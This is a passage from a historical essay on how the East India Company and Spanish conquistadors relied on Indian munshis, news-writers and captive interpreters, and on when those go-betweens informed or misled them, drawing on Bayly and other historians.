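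The last step, deciding what the report meant, is the least well documented. The Company sometimes had more than one source to compare. Its files for 1780 contain a separate newsletter from Poona, and the nawab of Arcot had been writing about the Marathas since at least 1778, when he complained that they were blocking newsletters about their movements. But officials could also receive more newsletters than they could handle. In 1830 a munshi named Jawlanath was making selections from the newsletters for the Company's representative in Delhi, and someone wrote occasional notes in English in the margins, perhaps while trying to understand them.

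The number of newsletters the Company received is a poor guide to how much it knew. Its representative in Poona received many Persian newsletters from dozens of courts in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, but they apparently lay unread until the historian Ganda Singh unsealed them in 1939. The office may already have known what was in them, or nobody may have had time to read them.

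Controlling the post was nearly as useful to the Company as reading it. In the late 1830s the ruler of Awadh, in north India, still had his own dak, or postal service, connecting him with fourteen cities from Delhi to Baroda. The Company made him give up this symbol of authority and in return carried his letters free in its own post.

### The Resident and his munshi

The Company's representative at an Indian court, called a Resident, dealt directly with the ruler. The governor-general and his council supervised the most important Residents themselves. Their role varied by place. The Residents with Sindhia, a powerful Maratha ruler, and with the raja of Berar were more or less ambassadors, whereas the Resident in Delhi after 1803 effectively governed in the emperor's name.

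A Resident could learn about crops, roads and forts by touring. In 1782 the governor-general told the Resident at Lucknow to gather information about the state of Awadh, and William Sleeman toured it for the same purpose in 1849 and 1850, before the Company annexed it. To learn about the court's business, however, a Resident depended on his munshi, the Indian secretary who handled his Persian correspondence.

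Wilkinson, in *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* (2019), examines the partnerships between the Company's Residents at Indian courts and their munshis from 1798 to 1818. In those years the Company forced or persuaded the rulers of Hyderabad, Poona and Nagpur, as well as Sindhia, to accept alliances that made them its dependants. A munshi translated and interpreted for the Resident, and he knew how to write to a prince. Persian letter-writing was a literary art with its own models and a place for poetry. Bayly, according to Roque, thought that the British never understood the subtle politics of its flowery style. Even a Resident who spoke decent Persian might miss that a compliment was slightly less warm than the one before.

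Ceremony needed the same kind of judgement. A ruler might greet his visitor at the threshold, at the edge of the carpet or somewhere in between, and everyone in the room would understand what his choice implied. At Nagpur, around the beginning of 1804, a munshi arranged the first meeting between the raja and the new Resident, Mountstuart Elphinstone, who was in his twenties. If Elphinstone had stopped on the wrong part of the carpet, he could have conceded something his successors would spend years trying to win back.

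Long experience made the Residents' Indian staff valuable. In 1811 John Baillie, the Resident at Lucknow, said that his munshi Ali Naqi Khan had served him for thirty years. Cursetji Sait also served for thirty years, but at the Poona Residency rather than under one man, and he outlasted several Residents. His knowledge therefore stayed in Poona, and a new Resident there would have known far less than he did about the court, its quarrels and the previous Residents' promises.

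A Resident had to appear in charge while leaving much of the work to a munshi who understood the court better than he did. Wilkinson describes worries inside the Company about who was really conducting its business and whether anyone could check. She also describes resentment of the munshis at court. Some munshis did abuse their position, and the Company dismissed at least one for corruption. But she concludes that the relationship usually benefited both Resident and munshi, and that the munshi bore most of the risk.

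Watts had a similar experience at Murshidabad, where he employed an Indian agent, a *vakil*, to speak for him at court. When the nawab lost patience with Watts, he first banned the vakil. When he suspected the English of smuggling ammunition to Kasimbazar, he threatened to cut off the boatmen's noses and ears. He threatened Watts too, but harming Watts would have meant war. A munshi had no fleet to defend him if he offended the court where he worked, and he lost both his salary and his protector if he offended the Company.

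### A tip from a friend

A munshi also knew other munshis, clerks and news-writers, who had studied the same books and written the same kinds of letter, and who between them worked for every ruler in the region. In the spring of 1799, a friend in the service of a rival power told the munshi of William Palmer, the Resident at Poona, that the Peshwa and Sindhia were planning to attack the Nizam of Hyderabad and form an alliance with Tipu Sultan of Mysore. Palmer reported this to the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, on 8 April.

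The tip, if true, was extremely important, because the Nizam had become the Company's ally the year before and some of his troops were with the army it had sent against Tipu. Wilkinson places the tip before the war, but that army had entered Mysore in early March. The munshi may have heard the news earlier, or Palmer may have waited for something to support it.

The friend told the munshi, the munshi told Palmer, and Palmer wrote to Wellesley. Palmer probably did not know the friend, could not question him and had to judge the story largely by what he thought of the munshi. Tipu had been trying to find allies against the Company, so a false story of this kind would have sounded plausible. Nobody found out how serious the plan was, because the Company's army stormed Tipu's capital on 4 May and killed him.

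The news reached Palmer because two Indian secretaries knew each other, and he could hardly have learned it any other way. His own spies might have reported troop movements, but the troops had not moved yet.

### Bayly's argument

*Empire and Information* (Bayly, 1997) describes how the British recruited networks of Indian spies for military, political and social information, and how often officials misread what they learned. In Roque's summary of its central claim, the British conquered India, and the north in particular, mainly because they could manipulate what Indians knew about India. Before the 1780s the Company had only the patchy practical information that a trader needs. During the wars of the next thirty years it worked its way into the courts of the north Indian plains and took over their runners, writers and post routes, which it used until about 1830.

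The Company had few alternatives to Indian informants. It did not have a large population of European planters and settlers to ask, as the historian David Arnold points out in *All ears to the ground* (1997), a review in Times Higher Education. Arnold reads Bayly as arguing that good intelligence was as important to the Company as any military or economic asset.

Bayly supports this by pointing out that the British did much worse in Nepal, Burma and the Punjab, where they could not get into the local networks. This comparison is better evidence than a list of useful spies because it includes places where the Company lacked them. One could object, though, that mountains, jungle and strong armies would have slowed the Company anyway.

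A further difficulty with the argument is that the networks of the plains were open to nearly everyone. The Peshwa and other rulers had writers in Delhi, and Siraj ud-Daulah had spies all round Watts's house. As late as 1836, the governor-general noted that "Princes and others who can afford it have their news-writers". If the Company's rivals were buying information from the same people, these purchases cannot by themselves explain why the Company won. They do explain why foreigners who could not have found their way around a Maratha court on their own were not at a serious disadvantage there.

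The Company's advantages were probably in money and organisation. It could pay regularly, while the Peshwa's man in Delhi was begging for funds. Its relays were about three times as fast as his messengers, although that compares the Company's best routes with a party travelling through dangerous country. It also collected reports in Calcutta from courts all over India, so someone there could notice that Poona and Mysore were becoming friendly. But the Company depended on Indians to write nearly all the reports it handled.

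### What the Company could not hire

Bayly distinguishes between information and knowledge. In Roque's account, information is the loose, everyday material that many people share and believe, and knowledge is information that a society has organised and classified. A report that Mir Jafar stayed away from court today is information, while a secretary's understanding of the ranks, offices and families at court, which lets him judge whether the absence is an insult, is knowledge. Fisher, following the anthropologist Bernard Cohn, uses the two words almost the other way round, so that knowledge became information only after people had processed and coded it. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it can confuse anyone who reads both Bayly and Fisher.

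Bayly divides Indian rulers' knowledge into two kinds. Patrimonial knowledge was detailed knowledge of a ruler's own nobles and great men. Affective knowledge came from shared faith and intermarriage.

The Company could acquire some knowledge of the first kind. Watts's assessment of the tempers, finances and connections of the leading men at Murshidabad is a modest example. A munshi with thirty years at one court must have known much more.

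A Company Resident could learn that Mir Jafar had married the old nawab's sister, but he could not attend the wedding as a cousin, hear what the aunts thought of the match or pray beside the bridegroom's father every Friday. Much of the important information at an Indian court spread through such family and religious gatherings, as well as through bazaar gossip and the women who arranged marriages. Munshis had access to only some of it because they could use their Persian and their manners at almost any court, and so often worked in cities where they had few relatives.

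A few Britons married into Indian families. James Kirkpatrick, the Resident at Hyderabad, married a young noblewoman from a family close to the Nizam's government. The Company wanted to know what went on inside such families, but his superiors became suspicious and investigated him.

Arnold finds Bayly's version of the encounter between the British and Indians reassuringly civilised, but sometimes hard to reconcile with the hatred, bewilderment and repression that people reported at the time. His point applies to informants too, since someone who hates or fears an official will not tell him much. Bayly does allow for some of this. He links the worst British fantasies about Indians to the places where British information was thinnest, and the failure to foresee the rebellions of 1857 to years of misreading.

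Affective knowledge did not always protect rulers, either. Siraj ud-Daulah shared a faith with Mir Jafar, who was also his great-uncle by marriage. The nawab suspected him enough to dismiss him, but took him back into the army before Plassey. Watts had no such ties to Mir Jafar, but he had seen his signature on a secret treaty with the Company.

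## What happened where the Company could not recruit informants?

The Company's wars became slower and more expensive on the frontier beyond the northern plains. Bayly (1997), in *Misinformation and failure on the fringes of empire*, blames much of this on a "virtual information famine". The contrast between the plains and the frontier is his best evidence that informants mattered.

The contrast between the plains and the frontier only partly resembles a natural experiment, because the supply of informants was not the only thing that changed. The Company was the same organisation in both places, with the same kinds of troops and the same treasury, but the climate, terrain and opposing armies also differed.

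| Opponent | War | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 1814–16 | Nepal lost its western conquests but stayed independent |
| Burma | 1824–26 | Burma lost territory but kept its king |
| Afghanistan | 1838–42 | The Company lost its Kabul garrison and withdrew |
| Punjab | 1845–46, 1848–49 | The Company annexed the Punjab |

### Nepal

By 1814 the kings of Gorkha, who ruled Nepal, had spent decades conquering their neighbours in the hills, including the provinces of Kumaon and Garhwal to the west. The governor-general, Lord Moira, sent four armies against them. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Anglo-Nepalese War*, the Nepalis, with five to eight thousand men, repeatedly defeated three of these armies.

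The British were short of basic local facts. A catalogue at The National Archives lists a memorandum on the roads into the hills, written by the magistrate at Gorakhpur, among the Company's letters from October and November 1814. He was still collecting this information as the war with Nepal began. At the end of October, Major-General Gillespie attacked the hill fort of Kalunga, in Garhwal, and was shot dead. *Letters from the western front*, in Nepali Times, recounts that his successor then found the fort's only water supply and cut it off. The Nepali commander escaped by night, leaving behind hundreds of dead soldiers and family members. People living near the fort could have told Gillespie about the water before he attacked. The Nepali generals were sending detailed reports to Kathmandu by runner.

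But the Company had plenty of informants on some parts of Nepal's territory. *Before and after the Gorkha War, 1814-1816* (Cowan, 2026) uses the Company's published papers to show that, as early as June 1814, the Company invited anyone with useful knowledge to write in. Thomas Rutherford, a doctor who bought hemp from hill farmers for the Company, offered reports from "numerous agents dispersed all over Nepal". Hyder Hearsey, an adventurer who had crossed Kumaon and Garhwal, sent a map of the passes. He also recommended Harak Deva Joshi, an exiled Kumaoni politician who had once encouraged the Gorkhas to invade but had since become their enemy. The notes to *Knowing the Country* (Bayly, 1993) also mention Rutherford's attempts to use hill Brahmins' connections against Nepal.

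Cowan is writing about a modern border dispute and mainly wants to establish whether the Company knew where the Kali river rose, so his evidence is strongest on rivers, passes and trade. Such information would not have helped Gillespie much. The reports disagreed even about the passes. In October 1814 William Fraser, a political agent, wrote that Kumaon's passes into Tibet were harder than Garhwal's, though merchants used them more. By June 1815, Moira was calling the route through Kumaon the easiest. Fraser had taken much of his information from Joshi and warned that Joshi "in political matters must be considered an interested person".

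Moira also heard in October that Bam Sah, Nepal's governor in Kumaon, resented the faction in power at Kathmandu and might hand over the province, so he sent an agent to find out whether he would. But Bam Sah left only after the British had invaded, under an agreement signed on 27 April 1815.

Kumaon nevertheless provides the best comparison, because the enemy, the season and the Company's treasury were the same as on the other fronts. Twenty-five years of Gorkha rule had made the population so hostile that, according to a British gazetteer quoted by Cowan, most Kumaonis in Nepal's service deserted. Local people joined the British camp, brought food and reported "every movement of the enemy". The Company took the province in a few months.

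But those people gave the British much more than information. Desertion weakened the garrison, and the food kept the invaders in the field, so we can't tell how much the reports contributed. Garhwal also complicates the comparison, because Cowan argues that its people were just as willing to help, yet Gillespie attacked Kalunga there without knowing about the water.

Nepal signed a treaty in December 1815 and ratified it the following March, after a British army had advanced towards Kathmandu. It gave up its claims west of the Kali and had to accept a British Resident at court. The Nepalis minded the Resident so much that they asked the Chinese emperor to have that article of the treaty removed. The Company had to win a war to place a Resident in Nepal, whereas on the plains a Resident and his munshi had often given it access to a court before it conquered or subdued the state.

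### Burma

In May 1824 a British fleet sailed up the river to Rangoon, silenced its guns and landed troops in a deserted town. John Snodgrass, who published a history of the campaign in 1827, was the son-in-law and assistant political agent of the commander, Archibald Campbell, according to the Royal Collection Trust's *Narrative of the Burmese War*. Snodgrass writes that the Burmese chiefs had driven the people of the district, with their cattle, far beyond the surrounding forest. The British heard no rumours or intelligence from the other side and could only guess at what was happening beyond their own lines.

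In Nepal the Company could ask exiles and hemp dealers for information, but at Rangoon it had nobody to ask, and no food or boats. The expedition had arrived without the equipment to advance by land or water, apparently because its planners expected to find transport in the country. It advanced from Rangoon on 16 February 1825, nine months after landing, according to a contemporary chronology in Qatar Digital Library's *Travels from India to England*.

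According to the same chronology, an attack on the island of Ramree failed that February "through the treachery of the guides", with 28 British casualties. The guides may have betrayed the expedition, but its officers had an obvious interest in blaming them and could have mistaken a lost guide for a treacherous one.

Most British deaths in this war occurred outside battle. The National Army Museum's *First Burma War* attributes many of the losses to heatstroke and disease. The encyclopedia article *First Anglo-Burmese War* reports that, of a British force of 40,000, about 3,000 were killed and 12,000 died of disease. Ignorance may have contributed to those deaths, because if the army had known it would find the town empty, it could have brought boats or waited until the rains ended. But even a well-placed informant in Rangoon might not have known that the chiefs would clear the district until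 they gave the order.

The British won the First Anglo-Burmese War even though they began it knowing almost nothing about Burma. Campbell's army eventually fought its way up the Irrawaddy, and the king made peace at Yandabo in February 1826. Lost Footsteps' *The First Anglo-Burmese War (Part 1)* calls the war one of the most expensive in British imperial history. It was the first of three, and Cleaver's *First Anglo-Burmese War (1824–1826)* (2024) notes that Burma became a province of British India in 1886.

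### The Punjab

The Punjab fits Bayly's comparison least well, because for decades the Company did not try to conquer it. Ranjit Singh, who had built a Sikh kingdom there with a powerful modern army, kept peace with the British until he died in 1839. The British were not entirely shut out either, since Fisher lists Amritsar, one of Ranjit Singh's main cities, among the towns where the Company eventually had news-writers.

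*The paradoxes of ethnographic intelligence*, a study of why British intelligence failed to save the Indian empire, gives a different explanation for the delay in conquering the Sikh kingdom. It argues that the Company's land borders stopped advancing wherever a regime was free of court intrigue, and that the Company then waited for something to change. After Ranjit Singh died, his heirs and ministers began killing one another. The Company fought two wars against the Sikhs and annexed their kingdom in 1849.

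Bayly's argument faces a serious difficulty. Divided courts produced people who wanted to talk to foreigners, but they also produced allies, deserters and commanders who held back their troops, as Mir Jafar did at Plassey. If division caused both the leaks and the victories, the Company would have done worse against united courts even if the information had made no difference.

The first Sikh war suggests that help from insiders could not make up for an opponent's strength. Many historians suspect two of the Sikh commanders, Lal Singh and Tej Singh, of colluding with the British. The British still underestimated the Sikh artillery, and at Ferozeshah in December 1845 they had more than two thousand men killed or wounded and came close to defeat.

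### Ghazni and Kabul

Bayly counts the Afghan war among the failures on the frontier, but the Company had a very good recruiter of informants there, Mohan Lal. He was born in Delhi in 1812 into a Kashmiri family that had supplied the Mughals with Persian secretaries. *Mapping the North-West Frontier* (Mahajan, 2025) describes how he studied at the city's new English college. He then met Alexander Burnes, a young Company officer, who hired him as a munshi for a journey to Bukhara at a thousand rupees a year. They travelled through Afghanistan in local dress, and Mohan Lal called himself Hasan Jan. In the mid-1830s he collected news in Kandahar for another British officer.

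The Company invaded Afghanistan in 1839 to replace its ruler, Dost Muhammad, with a former king, Shah Shuja. In July its army reached the fortress of Ghazni without its heavy siege guns. Abdul Rashid Khan, a nephew of Dost Muhammad, defected to the British and told them that the garrison had walled up every gate except the one facing Kabul. The garrison had left that gate usable so that it could stay in touch with Dost Muhammad. A passage from William Dalrymple's history of the war, quoted by Leicester Galleries, says that Abdul Rashid Khan surrendered to Mohan Lal, whom he knew from Kandahar, and that Mohan Lal drew this information out of him. On 23 July the British blew in the gate and took the fortress.

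The newspaper report in Qatar Digital Library's *Scrapbook of newspaper cuttings about Afghanistan* also credits the prince, but it doesn't mention Mohan Lal when explaining how the general learned about the gate. British scouts might have noticed people using the Kabul gate, but they could hardly have seen that the other gates were bricked up on the inside, and an assault on one of those would probably have failed. Mohan Lal was also a foreigner in Afghanistan, but the right insider came to him through an acquaintance he had made years earlier.

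He went on to build a network in Kabul, where the British had stayed to support Shah Shuja. Mahajan, drawing on Dalrymple, says Mohan Lal warned his superiors of the coming danger but they ignored him. *Mohan Lal*, a short biography on a website about the British Empire, explains that they did not want to hear it. The envoy, William Macnaghten, was about to leave for a better post and had just cut the payments to chiefs who controlled the passes to India. Accepting the warnings would have meant admitting that his policy was failing.

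In November 1841 a crowd killed Burnes in his house, and the city revolted. Mahajan credits Mohan Lal with trying to broker a peace and with arranging the assassination of important chiefs. Neither helped the garrison. About sixteen thousand soldiers and camp followers left Kabul in January 1842, and nearly all of them died or were captured.

Mohan Lal had reason to stress how often he had been right, because he was in debt after the war and felt that the British had not paid him what he deserved. Officials in an occupied city also hear many warnings, and people remember the ones that come true. Mahajan also cites historians who find that British officers had produced several competing pictures of Afghan politics. If so, Macnaghten could always find one that supported what he was already doing, and another informant would only have given him another report to choose from.

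### 1857

Sixteen years after the Kabul rising, the Company failed to foresee a much larger one in the part of India it thought it knew best. In May 1857 Indian soldiers at Meerut killed their officers and marched on nearby Delhi. Mutiny and revolt spread across the northern plains, where the Company had once paid for access to every court.

After 1830, according to Roque's account of Bayly, the British relied less on the old networks and more on a bureaucracy that collected statistics, revenue records and surveys, and ranked this "useful knowledge" above what Indians told it. Bayly (1997) argues in his conclusion that much of their deeper social knowledge meanwhile withered, as British society in India became more hierarchical and government more routine. They had very few sources below the district office, so an official could look up who owned a field but might not know what the owner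 was saying about him.

The historian John Kaye was among those taken by surprise. *The information order, the Rebellion of 1857–9 and pacification* (1997), an earlier chapter of Bayly's book, reports that in 1853 Kaye was confident about how much the British were learning about Indians. After the rebellion he was struck by the "almost electric" speed with which the rebels spread news of British disasters, which he blamed on religious networks and the servants of declining Muslim courts. The rebels also used the Company's own innovations. Arnold's review in Times Higher Education mentions the new postal service and printing presses alongside placards and proclamations.

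The Company's informants might have missed the rising even if they had still been in place. *The paradoxes of ethnographic intelligence* describes a revolt with no unifying leadership, in which regiments acted largely on instinct, and this would have left informants no plan to report. They could have reported the mood in the regiments, but British officers lived beside those soldiers every day and did not take their grievances seriously enough. In that respect, 1857 resembles Kabul more than Rangoon.

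The British then won, for reasons that had little to do with local informants. The electric telegraph let them coordinate across India and beyond. By one estimate in the same study, Sikh, Afghan and Nepali mercenaries made up 80 per cent of the forces that retook the rebel areas. Men from places where the Company had struggled to find informants were now fighting for it. Some fought for loot, and some Sikhs fought to avenge what they had suffered under the Mughals.

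### Information panics

A government with too little reliable local information could miss an uprising, but it could also see conspiracies everywhere, which Bayly calls an "information panic". According to Roque, Bayly thought these panics began where British institutions were in contact with a local society that officials could not understand. Officials there worried about secret letters, drumming, and agitators dressed as holy men, and came to believe in well-poisoners, religious fanatics and the Thugs, supposedly a vast hereditary brotherhood that strangled travellers. Kaye had cited British intelligence about the Thugs as a triumph of colonial knowledge, but Bayly treats such beliefs as "evidence of the limitations of colonial power and knowledge".

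A panic could start from something officials did not understand. In early 1857, village watchmen across northern India began passing chapatis, flat loaves of bread, between villages, with instructions to bake more and send them on. British magistrates questioned the carriers, who mostly did not know what the chapatis meant. Some officials suspected a signal for revolt, while others thought it was a charm against disease, and historians still disagree. An official with trusted friends in a few villages might have learned that the villagers were just as puzzled.

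Roque finds the concept innovative but loosely defined. It is hard to say how wrong or how frightened officials must be before their suspicion counts as a panic, especially since some of the conspiracies they feared were real. The concept does explain how the same government could exaggerate the Thugs and overlook the mutiny. Without people who can tell a rumour from a plot, an official can either believe every alarm or ignore them all, and will often be wrong either way. Panics may also have reduced the supply of informants, because people who see their neighbours arrested because of a rumour have good reason to avoid the authorities.

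### How much weight the comparison can bear

Roque reads Bayly as arguing that the British could not conquer Nepal and Burma because they could not get hold of the local means of gathering information. Bayly himself concludes more cautiously that conquest "proved difficult and costly" where enemies shut the British out. He also begins his chapter on the frontier by crediting the Company's success in India to its command of the sea and the revenues of Bengal, and says that knowledge of the country let it use them well.

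Informants alone did not decide whether the Company won. It beat Nepal and Burma with poor information, and it lost its garrison in Kabul despite having a network of informants in the city. A shortage of informants does seem to have made the Nepalese and Burmese wars longer and bloodier, but we can't measure by how much, because the frontier also had mountains, fevers and opponents who were harder to divide. The Company left most of Nepal independent, but that is not good evidence that it failed. Cowan argues that Moira went to war mainly for a secure border and a trade route through Kumaon, and he got both.

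The Company could also survive its ignorance. Its army stayed at Rangoon for nine months, with ships to supply it and Bengal's taxes to pay for reinforcements. Cortés, with a few hundred men, had come close to losing everything in Tlaxcala. A mistake that set the Company back a season could have ended his expedition. The frontier wars therefore probably understate how much a small force needed local informants, but they provide no direct evidence of this, because the Company fought all of them with large armies.

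## Why did interpreters and informants serve invaders, and when did they mislead them?

The Company fought some of its frontier wars with hardly any informants. Invaders who had informants needed to decide how far to trust them, which depended largely on why the informants were helping.

### What they stood to gain

Many of the first interpreters had no choice. In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba seized two Maya men near Cape Catoche in Yucatán. Taladoire (1987), in *Gerónimo de Aguilar et les interprètes de Cortés*, recounts that the Spaniards took them to Cuba, baptised them Melchor and Julianillo, and tried to teach them Spanish. The next year the Spaniards took them on a second voyage and watched them constantly in case they escaped. Taladoire infers that the Spaniards valued the two men but had few illusions about their feelings.

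Enrique, who interpreted for Ferdinand Magellan in the Philippines, was a slave whom Magellan had bought in Malacca, on the Malay coast. Enrique's wages belonged to someone else, and in 1540, nearly twenty years after the voyage, Magellan's heirs were still claiming his back pay and that of a second slave interpreter, Jorge.

The Totonacs of Cempoala wanted protection from the Mexica. Once they had sent men with Cortés, they needed him to win, because Moctezuma would surely punish them if Cortés lost. The Tlaxcalans had their own rivalry to pursue and got Cholula back as an ally. Mir Jafar, who negotiated with Watts in Bengal, feared for his life and wanted the throne for himself and his family.

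Pay and office mattered more once invaders had established themselves. Mohan Lal went to Bukhara for a thousand rupees a year. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* notes that Residents also gave their munshis *khilats*, or robes of honour. At an Indian court these carried prestige as well as monetary value.

Invaders could get some idea of what a go-between might lie about from his reasons for serving. The Tlaxcalans hated Moctezuma, but the Spaniards could not trust them to describe Cholula fairly. A news-writer would probably keep writing as long as he was paid. A captive might work well for years and then run away when he got the chance. Three of the four go-betweens in the best-known failures were captives or slaves, and the fourth had spent nine years among the Spaniards before he got home.

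### The only person who understood both sides

An invader with one interpreter had no way of checking that interpreter's words, even with his whole army present. Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, in which one person acts for another but has his own interests and does much of the work where the other can't observe it.

When the Spaniards seized Moctezuma, Malintzin gave him her own advice, according to Díaz del Castillo. In the passage Ríos Castaño quotes, she tells Moctezuma, "I advise you to go with them", and says that the Spaniards will treat him with respect if he goes and kill him if he refuses. Cortés wanted him to go. If she had told Moctezuma to shout for his guards, the Spaniards would have found out when the guards arrived. Ríos Castaño points out that Díaz del Castillo knew no Nahuatl and asks who could have checked her words for him. He may have got them from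 Malintzin herself.

Invaders could judge an interpreter by results, such as whether food arrived, but bad results had more than one explanation. According to Taladoire, the Spaniards at Cozumel in 1519 first communicated by signs, although they had Melchor with them. In Memórica's account, however, Cortés summoned the island's chiefs through him. Taladoire thinks Melchor may still have known too little Spanish or may not have wanted to help, and Cortés would not have been able to tell which.

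This ambiguity later helped commanders who had lost men and had to explain themselves to a king. Instead of admitting a bad decision, they could blame the treachery of an interpreter, who was usually dead or gone and could not dispute the charge. We need to ask which parts of such an accusation someone on the invader's side could have seen.

### Melchor in Tabasco

The governor of Cuba had told Cortés in writing to treat Melchor kindly so that he would stay, but Melchor left after about a month. In March 1519 the people of Potonchán resisted the Spaniards, who fought their way into the town. The next morning Cortés ordered Alvarado to scout inland with a hundred men and take Melchor along, but nobody could find him. Díaz del Castillo says that Melchor had left his Spanish clothes hanging in a palm grove and gone off by canoe in the night. Cortés was annoyed, and he worried about what Melchor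 might tell the enemy.

Melchor's escape is hardly in doubt, since the whole camp knew he was missing. The rest of the story comes from the people he fled to. In Díaz del Castillo's account, a prisoner told Aguilar that Melchor had advised the local people to attack by day and night because the Spaniards were so few. After losing a much larger battle, the chiefs repeated this and said that Melchor had since run away from them too. Díaz del Castillo adds that the Spaniards later learned the chiefs had sacrificed him because his advice had done them so much harm.

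The chiefs were asking for peace, so it suited them to blame an outsider who wasn't there. They had also fought the Spaniards before Melchor joined them, so he can't have started the war. In *Bernal Díaz del Castillo y “sus” conquistas de Tabasco (1517-1525)*, Jiménez Abollado finds that Díaz del Castillo's history contradicts other sources on some of the Spaniards' actions in the region, which is another reason for caution about details that only Díaz del Castillo supplies.

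If Melchor did give this advice, it was sound. He knew how many Spaniards there were and had lived among them for two years, so he could give the people of Potonchán the kind of inside knowledge that the Cempoalans would soon give Cortés. His escape did the Spaniards little lasting harm, because they already had Aguilar to interpret.

### Enrique at Cebu

Magellan, a Portuguese captain in Spanish service, reached Cebu in April 1521. In *The History of Micronesia*, a collection of source documents, Levesque argues that Magellan's interpreter, Enrique, came from Sumatra or the Moluccas and could not speak the language of Cebu. He cites Maximilian of Transylvania, who interviewed survivors of the voyage in Spain. In Maximilian's account, Magellan spoke Spanish to Enrique, who spoke to a man at court who had been in the Moluccas, and that man spoke to the ruler, Humabon. Whether he was this man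 or a Siamese trader, as Oyzon (2024) writes in *Rereading Casi Casi*, the second interpreter was on Humabon's side of the conversation.

Enrique could be honest and still leave Magellan with a one-sided view of the island. According to Inquirer's *Enrique, Magellan’s elusive slave*, he could not talk to ordinary people. What Magellan heard about local quarrels came largely from rulers. One of them, Humabon, had a rival, Lapulapu, on the neighbouring island of Mactan. Magellan attacked Mactan on 27 April and died there.

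Antonio Pigafetta, an Italian who kept the fullest account of the voyage, blamed Enrique for the massacre that followed. The Filipino historian Ambeth Ocampo retells Pigafetta's story in the Inquirer's *Massacre in Cebu*. Magellan's will gave Enrique his freedom and ten thousand maravedís, but Duarte Barbosa, Magellan's brother-in-law and one of the two new commanders, refused to honour it. Enrique was in bed with a wound from the battle when Barbosa told him that he would remain a slave and belong to Magellan's widow, and threatened to flog him unless he went ashore. Enrique went, told Humabon that the Spaniards were about to leave, and advised him to seize the ships and their goods. On 1 May Humabon invited the officers to dinner, promising jewels for the king of Spain. Twenty-four men went ashore, and the Cebuanos killed most of them. Juan Serrano, the other commander, stood wounded and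 bound on the beach and shouted that everyone was dead except the interpreter.

Pigafetta was on board that day, his face swollen from a poisoned arrow. He could have known about the quarrel with Barbosa, which took place on the ship. But he could only have learned what Enrique said to Humabon ashore if someone told him later, and nobody who could have told him seems to have come back. He probably worked out the plot from the massacre.

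Juan Sebastián Elcano, who brought the last ship home, told an official inquiry in Spain that the slave Enrique had betrayed them because Barbosa called him a dog. The two men questioned with him did not mention this. The Spanish naval historian Martín Fernández de Navarrete, whose objections Levesque translates, noted that Elcano had once joined a mutiny against Magellan and now blamed him for everything. Navarrete also found Enrique's name on a list of those who died at the banquet, and thought that Humabon would have spared an accomplice. The list is weak evidence of Enrique's death, however, because the men who sailed away may have counted everyone they left behind as dead.

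Other writers explain the massacre without Enrique. The Portuguese historian João de Barros says that neighbouring kings offered Humabon peace if he would kill the Christians. Oyzon cites two accounts, both traced to members of the expedition, in which Lapulapu threatened to destroy Humabon unless he attacked. *The Cebu Massacre 1521* (2021), a blog post, quotes a survivor who said the main trouble was the violation of women. Oyzon also suggests that the rite of brotherhood between Magellan and Humabon, which Pigafetta spelled *casi casi*, may have meant something like a pretend friendship. He calls this reading tentative because it depends on reconstructing a word from an Italian's spelling.

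After Mactan, Humabon had a stronger rival and a beaten ally, which was reason enough to change sides. Enrique may have told him that the ships were leaving and that he had to act soon. If so, Enrique would have been an important informant, but Humabon had his own reasons for the plot.

### The man who described Quivira

In 1540 Francisco Vázquez de Coronado led an expedition north from Mexico in search of rich cities, but found farming towns in what is now New Mexico. At one of them, Cicuye, his men met a captive from the plains whom they called El Turco because they thought he looked like a Turk. He told them about a country called Quivira. According to Pedro de Castañeda, a soldier who wrote a history of the expedition about twenty years later, El Turco said it had a river two leagues wide, fish as big as horses, and a lord who napped in the afternoon under a tree hung with little gold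 bells.

The Spaniards tested him by showing him ornaments made of another metal, and he said they weren't gold. This convinced them that he knew what gold was, but the test could not show whether there was any in Quivira.

In April 1541 Coronado set out across the plains with his whole army. Another captive, Ysopete, who came from Quivira, kept saying that the Turk was lying, but nobody took much notice until people on the plains described Quivira as a place of straw houses. Coronado sent most of the army back and rode on with about thirty horsemen and the Turk in chains. They found villages of grass houses in what is now Kansas, but no gold. The Spaniards strangled the Turk. According to Castañeda, he confessed that the people of Cicuye had asked him to get the army lost on the plains so that it would come back too weak to fight.

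Coronado told the king much the same in October 1541, saying that the guides had lied on the advice of the local people, to get his men and horses into a desert where they would starve. He had spent a fortune and found nothing, so he badly needed such an explanation, and the confession came from a prisoner whom his men were about to kill. The plot is still believable, because the people of Cicuye had good reason to want the Spaniards dead once the Spaniards were holding two of their leaders.

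The Turk also wanted to go home, and more of his story may have been true than the Spaniards realised. Some of it fits the Mississippi, where Hernando de Soto's expedition met large fleets of canoes that same summer, some carrying chiefs who sat under awnings. The Turk communicated partly by signs, and his listeners kept asking about gold, so he could have started by describing a real river and then agreed to the rest.

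### Paquiquineo and the Jesuits

In 1561 a Spanish ship took Paquiquineo, a young man from a chief's family, away from Chesapeake Bay. It is unclear whether he went willingly. He met the king in Spain and then went to Mexico, where he was baptised and took the name of the viceroy, Luis de Velasco. In 1566 he sailed with a Spanish party that was supposed to settle in his homeland but failed to find the bay.

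He got home in September 1570 as guide and interpreter to eight Jesuits under Juan Baptista de Segura. They brought a boy, Alonso de Olmos, and no soldiers, and they relied on Don Luis, as they called him, to speak for them and find them food. They soon learned that the country had suffered six years of famine. Don Luis soon left them to live with his own people, some distance away. In February 1571 he and other men returned and killed all the Jesuits, but spared Alonso.

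A Spanish force recovered the boy, Alonso, in 1572 and hanged several people, but never caught Don Luis. Nearly everything we know about the killings goes back to Alonso, through Jesuits who regarded the dead as martyrs and Don Luis as a Judas. But the case against Don Luis is much stronger than the case against Enrique. A survivor named him, the Jesuits' letters from September 1570 confirm how much they depended on him, and Segura, who had chosen to go without soldiers, was dead and could not shift the blame onto him.

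His reasons are harder to establish. The Jesuits said that he resented their criticism of him for taking several wives. Some historians think the missionaries gave offence by bartering for food with other villages. Feeding nine guests during a famine was also a burden. He had spent nine years in the Spanish empire and had seen what conquest had done to Mexico, so he may have wanted to keep soldiers from following the priests.

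### Ways of checking, and their price

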